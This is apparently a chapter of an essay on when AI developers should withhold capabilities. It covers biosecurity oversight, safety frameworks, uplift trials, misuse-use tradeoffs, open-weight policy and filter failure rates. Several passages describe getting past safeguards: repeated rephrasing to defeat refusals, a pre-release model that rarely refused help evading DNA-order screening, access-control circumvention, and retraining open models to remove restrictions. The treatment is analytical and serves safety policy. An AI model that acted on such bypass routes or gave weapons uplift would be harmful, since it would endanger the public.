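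The same arithmetic works in reverse when anyone can block an initiative. If each of five committees can veto a vaccine study, the most pessimistic one decides, and too few good studies go ahead. The curse is therefore a reason to decide together, which does not always mean being more cautious.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, as an objection to their own argument, that many people we now admire acted alone against the opinion of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most others with access to them would presumably have voted against it. A reply called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a little extra unilateralism. Also,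 a good average record is not very reassuring about an act that could cause a pandemic, because a single disaster could outweigh a long run of successes.

### Precaution on both sides

Nobody knows how likely such a disaster is, so people often appeal to the precautionary principle. The modest version, which governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people would disagree with that, since people insure their houses without proof that they will burn down. A stronger version would forbid any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe.

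The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. If a developer lets its model discuss virology freely, the model may help an attacker. If the developer restricts the model, the restriction may delay a vaccine, and people may die in a natural epidemic. The developer can't rule out either outcome, so the principle forbids both choices. Sunstein thought people believe the principle gives them an answer only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

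Sunstein still left room for special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner similarly proposed that we may choose the option with the least bad worst case when we have no reliable probabilities, care little about what we would gain by taking the risk, and could face unacceptable outcomes from the alternatives. The second condition matters most for AI models. Very few anonymous users have a good use for instructions to make a particular virus more contagious, so society loses little when a model refuses to provide them. Refusing to discuss viruses at all would fail that condition, because doctors, students and vaccine researchers would lose a great deal.

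### How biologists restricted their own research

Biologists had to draw this line long before AI developers did. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even naturally resistant mice. A committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink considered such cases in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. It named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a pathogen more contagious or a vaccine ineffective, and recommended that research institutions review them before they began. The US government then set up a national advisory board on biosecurity.

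The board faced its hardest case in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. In December the board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials needed those details to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild.

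Flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments in January 2012. In February a WHO meeting favoured publishing everything, partly because nobody had a workable way to send the missing details only to scientists who needed them. The board examined revised manuscripts in March and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that year.

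Whichever side was right, the argument started too late, because two laboratories and the journals' reviewers already had the information by the time anyone asked whether it should exist. That same March, the US government began to require earlier review of federally funded "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could readily use to cause serious harm. The policy covered fifteen pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. The government added duties for research institutions in 2014 and guidance on pathogens that could cause a pandemic in 2017.

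The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these rules and lengthened the list of agents. Research fell into its first category if it met three conditions:

1. It involved a listed pathogen or toxin.
2. Experts would expect it to have one of nine listed outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or harder to treat.
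3. The institution or the funding agency judged that someone could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat.

The scientist made the first assessment. A committee at her institution checked it, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan for reducing the risks. The experiments could not start until the funding agency approved the plan. A second category, for pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, also required review by a government department. The method was practical mainly because of the list. A scientist could look up her organism in a few minutes, and most biologists would never need the committee.

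President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before this policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous. It also directed agencies to end funding for such research in countries of concern, such as China, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*.

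The replacement rules, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out fourteen months later. They ban federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. Research that only might have one of those outcomes needs review by the institution's committee and then by a new independent board. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

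The new policy keeps the list of outcomes and the institutional review but drops the list of agents. A good argument for dropping it is that no list can include an organism that nobody has made yet, but tuberculosis research shows the drawback. The 2024 policy had expressly left the tuberculosis bacterium off its list. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects will stay on hold because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged research paused until the agency's detailed requirements are in place.

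Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the new policy could be too loose or too strict. Other supporters of tighter rules share his worry about its vague wording, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

Privately funded research is mostly exempt from these policies unless it uses certain listed agents, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains. The 2026 policy also generally allows purely computational work, including the design of new organisms, and applies only when somebody proposes to make one. AI developers therefore have to look elsewhere for rules.

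### From experiments to capabilities

Developers have mostly written those rules themselves, in documents they call safety frameworks. A safety framework sets capability thresholds at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. These thresholds are based on what a model might enable its users to do, whereas a biosecurity committee considers what an experiment might produce.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new one. The company tests each model before release, and the public can't use a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

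A developer can apply stricter protections without being certain that a model is dangerous enough to need them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did so because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The protections included filters aimed at a narrow range of questions about weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model's parameters. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the decision rested partly on trials in which the model noticeably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. This is close to Gardiner's form of precaution, with strict measures on a few subjects and ordinary service on the rest.

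The frameworks are broadly similar but differ in detail. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) find that the frameworks mostly test for expert-level instruction that would let non-experts reliably produce and use a weapon, and that adds materially to what people could do without the model. But developers define a non-expert differently, compare the model with different alternatives and score the results in different ways, so one company's "below the threshold" may not mean the same as another's.

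The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes the method more uniform. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. It requires their developers to define risk levels in advance, decide which are acceptable, test the model against them, and hold back a model whose risks are not acceptable. Every signatory must assess certain risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The code covers copyright in a separate chapter, which also applies to developers of less capable models, so it already separates catastrophic hazard from copyright, two of the four grounds for withholding capabilities.

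### How much a model adds

A threshold of this kind makes sense only if models provide uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could get from search engines and textbooks. Sceptics doubt that they do, arguing that the information is mostly public and that the hard part of biology is practical skill, which people learn in the lab from someone who has it. They often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed even though it had money, laboratories and trained scientists.

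The early experiments supported them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet, too small to be statistically significant. The research institute RAND asked teams to plan attacks with and without a chatbot and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. But those studies used models from 2023 and looked only at answers and plans.

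Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this question in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to teach themselves a series of tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

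Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. One available model, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, so a model can evidently answer test questions correctly without enabling a beginner to do the lab work.

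The trial could easily have missed a real difference because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to do so. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, partly because both models and users are improving.

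Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting hazardous information from the models despite their safeguards.

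The Amazon study falls between the two. In it, 527 novices wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had AI help. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise a plan. The biological plans showed no material improvement. The radiological plans did, so Amazon changed the model and its filters, and the improvement in a repeat test was below the threshold. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are expert guesses about what would work.

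The answer also depends on what a developer compares its model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November trial in which ten novices used the company's new model, Beam, and ten used an existing rival, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The company acknowledges that 20 people are too few to settle anything, but the choice of rival matters more than the sample size. If Beam helps an attacker no more than a model he can already use, releasing it probably adds little danger. But if every developer compares its model only with the previous release, many small increases in danger can add up to a large one that no single test detects.

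The four trials published in 2026 all studied novices, but the people most able to misuse a model may not be novices. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases in which its models could have supported the development of biological weapons (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Two involved researchers who wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. The company did not see the cases as signs of an imminent attack. It was more concerned that researchers linked to hostile states routinely got around its access controls. A trial with undergraduates provides very little evidence of how much a model could help such researchers.

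The sceptics are right that nobody has shown a beginner making a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help, and the best laboratory evidence suggests that models of mid-2025 would not have helped most beginners much. The sceptics' case is weaker for trained scientists and for work done on a computer, and the models have changed since then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on the same virology test, where experts average 21.6%. Given the harm a dangerous virus could do, this evidence seems enough to justify restrictions that have little effect on everyone else, but not a ban on help with ordinary biology.

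### A short list and very strong safeguards

A restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe has to work almost every time. When Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it claimed that the model refused 98% of requests about biological weapons, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). That rate would be excellent for a filter that blocks cartoon characters, where a failure does little harm. But if each attempt to get around the refusals had an independent 2% chance of success, a user who tried 35 phrasings of a question would be more likely than not to get an answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but a persistent user can combine many answers.

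Developers therefore rely on several safeguards that fail in different ways. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters switched off, using requests for help in evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The model refused only 2.1% of them. The outer filters blocked every request when switched on, so ordinary users would not have noticed the weakness, but someone who got past the filters would have met almost no resistance. OpenAI corrected the model before release, and it then refused all the requests. Outer filters are no help for a model that anyone can download, so some developers prefer to keep the most dangerous material out of the training data.

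Safeguards this strict are tolerable only if they cover very little. The list of restricted help should contain only the few kinds that would bring someone appreciably closer to causing mass casualties, such as ways to make a pathogen more contagious or to defeat a vaccine. It should leave out how viruses reproduce, why vaccines work and how a nurse can stop an infection from spreading on a ward, even though an attacker would need to know some of these things too. Developers will have to revise the list as models and biology change, and the paused tuberculosis projects show what can happen when its limits are unclear. Some vaccine researchers will have good reason to ask about items on the list, so developers should check who they are rather than answer everyone.

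## Two views that reject sorting restrictions by their moral reason

Some people think a developer can decide which capabilities to withhold without asking whether a refusal protects an actor, a novelist, a community or the victims of an epidemic. One group would consider only how much harm the refusal prevents and how much benefit is lost. Another would leave general-purpose models unrestricted and punish the people who misuse them.

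### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, apply a single test to faked nudes, scam emails and new toxins. They define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, and they keep to examples that most people would call harmful. Almost every attempt to stop misuse also stops some legitimate use, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They estimate it by multiplying two ratios:

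Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses caught ÷ average effect on uses caught)

The product is the harm a restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys. If the product is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, not counting the resources needed to build it.

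Suppose people ask an image generator for a million harmless pictures of named people and a thousand harassing ones, and each harassing picture does 500 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. The value ratio is 0.001 × 500, or 0.5. A filter that stops 90% of the harassing requests and 10% of the harmless ones has a targetedness ratio of 9, so the product is 4.5. If half of the blocked harassers get their pictures from another company, the product falls to 2.25. A cruder filter that stops 60% of the harassing requests and 40% of the harmless ones has a product of 0.75 even if nobody goes elsewhere, so the developer would do better without it.

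Anderljung and Hazell expected the filters of 2023 to do badly on this test. A filter that looks for violent words lets through "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid", and one that looks for sexual words may block a question about the breaststroke. Filters have improved since, but a developer still has to estimate all these numbers and can often only guess the average harm of a misuse.

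A developer or government can also choose when to act. Someone first acquires the means to do harm, then the harm reaches its victims, and then other people respond, a sequence Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse Chain. They generally favor intervening late in the chain, because more facts are available by then. For example, a chatbot can't easily tell whether a request for the most effective ways to hack a network comes from a criminal or from the network's own security consultant, but police have a better chance of finding out after a break-in.

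They think the case for restricting the capability itself is stronger when later measures are not enough, when the harm is large, and when a restriction can mostly spare legitimate users. Toxins meet these conditions fairly well. In 2021 two researchers reversed a drug-discovery model's preference for harmless molecules, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000 toxic ones on a six-year-old laptop. It is hard to protect a population against chemical attack, and the police would need to catch the attacker while he was still planning. Scam emails meet the conditions less well, because they look much like ordinary marketing and the recipient's mail program can catch many of them.

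For image generators, Anderljung and Hazell favour invisible watermarks, which barely affect honest users and help platforms find fakes later. They make an exception for DeepNude, an app built to remove the clothes from people in photographs, because it had so little legitimate use that they would be glad to see it removed entirely.

### Consent, ownership and decency as proxies

Anderljung and Hazell do not claim that only harm matters. Kaplow and Shavell (2003) come close to claiming this about law in general. In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, they argue that lawmakers should consider only how a policy affects people's well-being and how it distributes that well-being. They give rights and principles of fairness no weight of their own, though these may be useful as "proxy devices", a term from *Principles of Fairness Versus Human Welfare* (Shavell and Kaplow 2000).

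This view, applied to AI models, could explain most of the earlier arguments. Asking the actor is an easy way to find out whether the beer picture would hurt her. Copyright gives people a reason to write novels, and rules about decency spare people some distress. On this view, the developer should follow each rule only as long as it generally makes people better off.

Kaplow and Shavell argue mainly from a case in which everyone is in the same position. If people depict each other equally often, and each loses more by having to ask permission than they gain by being asked, then a rule requiring consent makes everyone worse off, and it is hard to say to whom the rule is fair. Kaplow and Shavell accept that real policies almost never affect everyone alike, but they think a principle that fails in so simple a case can't be sound in more complicated ones.

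This argument is weaker against consent than against some other principles, because the person depicted can waive the restriction. If people in the imaginary world mostly don't mind the pictures, they can say so, and the rule burdens them only with the trouble of asking. A restriction that nobody could waive would burden them much more.

### An image that nobody finds

Öhman's dilemma about the private deepfake is an obvious problem for anyone who counts only harm, because the woman in the image never learns of it and her life goes on as before.

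One response is to accept that the man who made it has done nothing wrong. *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009) defends this conclusion for covert watching that nobody discovers or publicises. It also recommends severe punishment for voyeurs who are caught, because discovery can do grave harm. The two positions are consistent, but they strangely imply that the friend who tells the victim causes the injury.

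Boonin (2017) instead questions whether such acts are harmless. He discusses Gerald Foos, a motel owner near Denver who reportedly spied on his guests for decades and called this harmless because they were unaware of it. Boonin doubts the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. Many utilitarians would agree with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), most twentieth-century utilitarians switched from measuring well-being by pleasure and pain to measuring it by whether people's desires are fulfilled, even if those people never find out. By that measure, the man has made the woman worse off, because she wants nobody to make such images of her.

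But then a man who wants his neighbours not to read erotica is worse off whenever they do, and Hart's objection to banning things because they distress other people applies again. Some philosophers therefore exclude desires too remote from a person's own life. For example, I may want starving strangers to be fed, but I don't benefit when they are. Excluding such desires gives plausible answers in both cases, since the image is of the woman and the neighbours' reading has little to do with the man next door. However, it requires first deciding whose business something is, which is much of what the defenders of consent wanted to establish. Kaplow and Shavell would find this restriction hard to adopt, because they count anything people value and don't want an analyst to overrule those values.

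A third answer is to judge rules instead of single acts. The man is a poor judge of whether his file will stay private, partly because he wants to keep it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consequentialists usually recommend following good general rules, because people lack the information to calculate the consequences each time and tend to make mistakes in their own favour. A developer has even less information, since it sets one policy for millions of users. Refusing all such requests will almost certainly prevent more harm than guessing which files will leak.

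This is enough to justify the refusal. But it does not explain how the man wronged the woman if the file never leaks, since on this account the rule that binds him exists because of other men's files. Anyone who thinks the woman has a complaint of her own needs an argument like Benn's or Kirkpatrick's.

### Small harms, many times over

Adding up harms also leads to some uncomfortable rankings. Suppose one restriction would prevent 50 million infringing copies of novels a year, each costing an owner $10, for a total of $500 million. Another would lower the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills ten million people by one in a million, which saves ten lives a year on average. At $10 million a life, that is worth $100 million. A company that could adopt only one should apparently choose the restriction on copying novels.

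In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that consequentialists should accept that enough small harms can outweigh a death. He suggests that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, and enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. If the steps continue up to death, and "worse than" is transitive, then some number of mild headaches is worse than a death. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to find a step at which no number of the lesser harm is worse than one instance of the greater harm, and perhaps say that one death is worse than the mutilation of everybody alive. Norcross also points out that people accept higher speed limits, which save many drivers a little time and kill a few of them.

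*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) discusses a related argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose we always give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. In a population of a million, we make this choice a million times, favoring each person once. Everyone gains a year but loses 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years, so everyone dies sooner than if we had always given the minutes.

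Parfit's argument is persuasive for decisions that a society makes repeatedly, like setting speed limits. It is less persuasive for an epidemic, because the epidemic's victims never receive the small benefits. Many philosophers accept that enough small harms can outweigh a somewhat larger one but deny that any number of them can outweigh a death.

A consequentialist can also dispute the figures. The $500 million is probably far too high, since most people who copy a chapter would not have bought the book, and they get some pleasure from reading it. The epidemic would also do a lot of damage besides the deaths. And if the restriction lowered the probability of an epidemic by one in 100,000, the benefit would be $1 billion and the ranking would reverse. But nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably, so the ranking depends on a guess.

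I think Anderljung and Hazell's preference for acting late gives the better answer. A large total harm does not by itself justify restricting the model. Damages can compensate publishers for most of their loss but cannot undo an epidemic, so it can make sense to spend more overall on protecting the novels, mostly through licences and lawsuits, while reserving the model's strongest safeguards for the virus.

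### Leaving general tools whole

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objects to safeguards of this kind because a language model can do almost anything with text. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he compares a model to a pen or a computer. Nobody can build a computer that can't send a blackmail threat, and he thinks the same is true of a model. He concludes that a developer that wants to prevent misuse has to keep the model to itself and let the public use it only through a narrow service.

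Howard thinks this would create its own danger. If AI becomes very powerful, whoever has the full model will have a large advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to supervise them. Criminals and rival states will try to steal the model, and large companies can train their own, so the restrictions would mainly bind honest people who can't afford to do the same. He would rather give everyone access, because he thinks most people are decent and many would use the models to find and fix weaknesses.

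Howard would regulate what people do with a model instead. He would punish whoever uses a model to commit a crime, and its maker only if the maker was negligent or clearly contributed. The Supreme Court treated the video recorder in much the same way in *Sony*. Howard would also protect dangerous equipment directly, such as DNA printers that could make a pathogen. Securing those machines is a big job, but a smaller one than controlling the world's computers.

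His weakest argument is that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The same is true of a virus in a freezer, and we still care who has access to it. He also thought in 2023 that society had plenty of time, citing an estimate of less than a 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. That looks less plausible now. But his point about power does not depend on when such AI arrives, and it is stronger if the models are more capable.

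The same approach returned in 2026. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, officials and commentators in Washington discussed restricting Chinese models. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, objected under the heading "Regulate conduct, not code", partly because American startups and scientists rely on open models. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies made a similar argument about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They asked for targeted legal and commercial remedies against unlawful copying rather than sweeping restrictions on the technique. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that a closed model's safeguards can stop a defender from using it to find and patch security holes.

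The Cato Institute defends free expression in similar terms. It wants scammers who use AI to be prosecuted like any other scammer, and it wants regulators to treat most applications involving speech as "innocent until proven guilty". Companies may set stricter rules for their own products, and users who dislike those rules can open an account elsewhere. But Cato also accepts some restrictions on the tool itself, saying that firms should prevent their models from producing malware or instructions for biological weapons.

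### Rules that few people check

Developers can already restrict conduct without altering the model by setting an acceptable-use policy, a legally binding list of things users may not do, usually in the terms of service or the licence. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 different prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy had 69, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six. All 30 banned illegal content, and 26 explicitly banned misinformation, but only seven mentioned weapons. Klyman suspects that some developers pay more attention to their reputations than to the size of the harm.

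A rule like this is only useful if somebody enforces it, and there is little evidence that anybody does. In a set of transparency reports that Klyman discusses, ten of fourteen developers gave some general information about enforcement, and only seven said whether they tell users the reason for a penalty. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its policy on generative AI. Companies have done more since then, at least against the most dangerous uses, as in the five biological cases that Anthropic disrupted in 2026.

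Even if the developer of an open-weight model could see what its users do, it might not be able to enforce its licence, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's parameters. The open developers in Klyman's sample nevertheless prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for the closed developers. One possible reason is that a long list is easier to adopt when nobody expects you to enforce it. The lists do have some effect, because companies with cautious lawyers tend to obey them, but they are unlikely to restrain harassers or terrorists, who don't have lawyers advising them to comply.

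Strict enforcement also has drawbacks. Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model banned uses that present a risk of injury and relate to operating heavy machinery, which could cover a good deal of ordinary robotics. Bans on drug-related content can hinder organisations that help addicts stay alive. A company that wants to catch people breaking its rules has to read users' conversations, so leaving capabilities in the model and policing their use may mean less privacy for every user.

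In practice, developers mix the two approaches by turning rules about conduct into restrictions on the tool. Klyman notes that OpenAI reduced the amount of erotic material in GPT-4's training data because its usage policy prohibited such content, and that many developers train their models to refuse what their policies forbid.

### When punishment comes too late

Punishing users works only if the police can find them and if punishment, or the threat of it, does some good. Shavell's argument about advance regulation suggests that neither is likely with someone who releases a virus. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defends openness where developers can manage the risks, but warns that it can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing every model, open or closed, before it can enter the market. The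 tests would cover help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and loss of human control. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* criticises the American government for leaving open models out of its review.

Howard would reply that we should guard the laboratory equipment and let defenders use the best models. Anderljung and Hazell also think that screening orders for dangerous chemicals is probably more important than restricting the AI model. But these checks can fail, so it is better to have more than one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also disputes that wider access automatically helps defenders more than attackers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. He wants mandatory tests rather than a ban. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI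 models* points out that his company could afford such tests more easily than a small open-source team could.

The argument also applies to some fake images. If someone posts a sexual deepfake of the teacher anonymously, the police may never identify him, and even if they do, she cannot get back every copy. That strengthens the case for making a general image model refuse to undress people.

It is much weaker for copyright. A publisher will rarely find the reader who copied a chapter, but one copy does very little damage. When the damage is large, the publisher can usually sue a website or a chatbot operator, and money can make up for most of the loss. The reader also doesn't have to bear all the responsibility. *Responsibility follows control* argues that a developer, a site that hosts models and a company that builds a product may each share the blame for an incident, because each could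 have prevented it in a different way.

The argument hardly applies to decency. When an adult reads a sex scene alone, there is no victim to compensate and, in most people's view, nobody to punish. If a company puts explicit pictures where passers-by or children will see them, the authorities know whom to fine. A fine cannot undo a child's exposure to the pictures, but an age check can prevent it without removing anything from the model adults use.

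### What each view predicts

If only expected harm matters, the robustness of a restriction should depend on how much damage a successful bypass would do and how much of that damage could be repaired later. Two restrictions that are alike in these respects deserve the same effort, even if one protects a person's face and the other a publisher's income. Any amount of collateral loss is acceptable if the restriction prevents more harm than it causes. Whoever can best judge the harm should have the power to waive the restriction. An actor's agreement would then be good evidence that a picture is harmless, but her refusal would not be final. An official could override it and pay her, as under a liability rule, if enough other people benefited. If there are cases where we would let an official do this to the novelist but not to the actor, although the harm is the same, they count against the view.

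Howard's approach predicts that a general-purpose model needs no robust restrictions, because the effort should go into catching offenders and guarding dangerous equipment. Innocent users should lose none of the model's abilities, though they may lose some privacy. The actor and the novelist can still give permission, which makes the user's act lawful but changes nothing in the software, since there is no restriction to lift. These predictions fail wherever there is a good case for building a refusal into a general model, as Cato accepts there is for biological weapons.

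## How hard a restriction must be to defeat

A filter that fails once in a thousand attempts sounds reliable, but people who badly want what it blocks will keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts follows the same formula as the unilateralist's curse:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.001 and a thousand attempts, that is about 63%. With p at one in a million, it is about 0.1%.

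The expected number of successes is n × p. Whether a developer should look at this number or at the chance of any success depends on what harm a success causes. Suppose people ask a chatbot for chapters of a novel a million times a year, and the filter fails once in a hundred times. At least one failure is practically certain, but the publisher's loss depends on the number of copies, which will be about 10,000. If each copy costs the publisher $10, it loses $100,000 a year, which a court can order the operator to pay. Halving the failure rate would save $50,000. Both *Cox* and near access-freeness leave room for some copying.

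Now suppose a single success would be ruinous. Halving the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% achieves nothing, because somebody will still get through in a million attempts. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, the developer has to reduce the failure rate to about one in a hundred million. Every improvement to the copyright filter saves some money, but improving a poor safeguard against a ruinous outcome may be worth very little until the safeguard becomes extremely good.

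Testing alone can hardly confirm such a low failure rate. If a safeguard blocks all of m independent test requests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/m. After 500 successful blocks, the rate could still be 0.6%, and confirming a rate of one in a hundred million would take about 300 million tests without a failure. Developers can combine safeguards instead. Two layers that each fail once in 10,000 attempts will together fail once in a hundred million, provided their failures are independent. But this requires each layer to work. When SecureBio asked an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra for help evading checks on DNA orders, the model rarely refused, so nearly all the protection on that task came from the filters around it.

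Real attempts are not independent, either. SecureBio (2026) reports in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, a post about its test of biology refusals, that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so asking again sometimes helps. But a filter that looks for a fixed list of words will block the same request every time. Users also differ in skill. If one user in 1,000 always gets through and the rest never do, the restriction's average failure rate is 0.001, but that one user gets everything he asks for.

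Someone who gets an answer about a virus still has to understand it, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, so a breach may not lead to an epidemic. The evidence on uplift suggests that very few breaches by beginners would, but it is much less reassuring about trained scientists. Suppose one breach in 10,000 leads to an epidemic. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, a thousand attempts carry a 63% chance of at least one breach but only about a 0.01% chance of an epidemic. Even so, a 0.01% chance of an epidemic that would kill ten million people amounts to a thousand deaths on average.

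A company that runs its own model can also limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after ten suspicious requests, a user with a 0.001 chance of success on each request has about a 1% chance of getting through before needing a new account. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit attempts. Once someone has retrained the model to remove a restriction and posted the result, other people can download it without defeating anything themselves. The chance of a single success therefore matters, even when the total harm would otherwise depend on the number of successes.

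### Whether the harm can be undone

Restrictions based on consent differ in how robust they need to be, so the moral ground for a restriction doesn't settle how robust it must be. If an image generator produces the beer picture by mistake, the actor can have it taken down, and the brewery can pay her and publish a correction. If it produces a sexual fake of the teacher and her pupils share it, nobody can retrieve every copy or make the pupils forget it. The teacher therefore needs a much stronger safeguard, even though both women have the same kind of complaint.

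Violations of property rights also vary in how far money can repair them. A court can compensate a publisher for unauthorized copies of a novel that is already in the shops. But if an unfinished draft gets into the training data, a chatbot might print the ending a year before publication. Money can then make up for lost sales, but the novelist can no longer decide when and in what form people first read her book.

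These cases suggest that how hard a restriction must be to defeat depends on whether the harm can be undone. A developer would then ask how much of the damage somebody could repair, and would not need to ask why the output was wrong.

| What gets through | Ground | Can it be undone? | Harm from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chapter of a published novel | Property | Mostly, with money | At most a lost sale |
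| The ending of an unpublished draft | Property | Only in part | Serious for one author |
| The beer picture | Consent | Mostly | Small |
| An intimate fake | Consent | No, once people copy it | Severe for one person |
| Decisive help with a virus | Catastrophic hazard | No | Possibly millions of deaths |

But reversibility does not set the standard by itself. An intimate fake and an epidemic are both irreversible, yet few people would demand the same failure rate for both. Suppose harassers ask an image generator for intimate fakes 100,000 times a year and its restriction fails once in a thousand requests. About a hundred women would suffer lasting harm each year, and halving the failure rate would spare about fifty of them. These harms add up, so the expected number of breaches matters, as it does for the novel. The developer should keep trying to reduce that number, and the effort is worthwhile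 even if the failure rate never reaches one in a hundred million.

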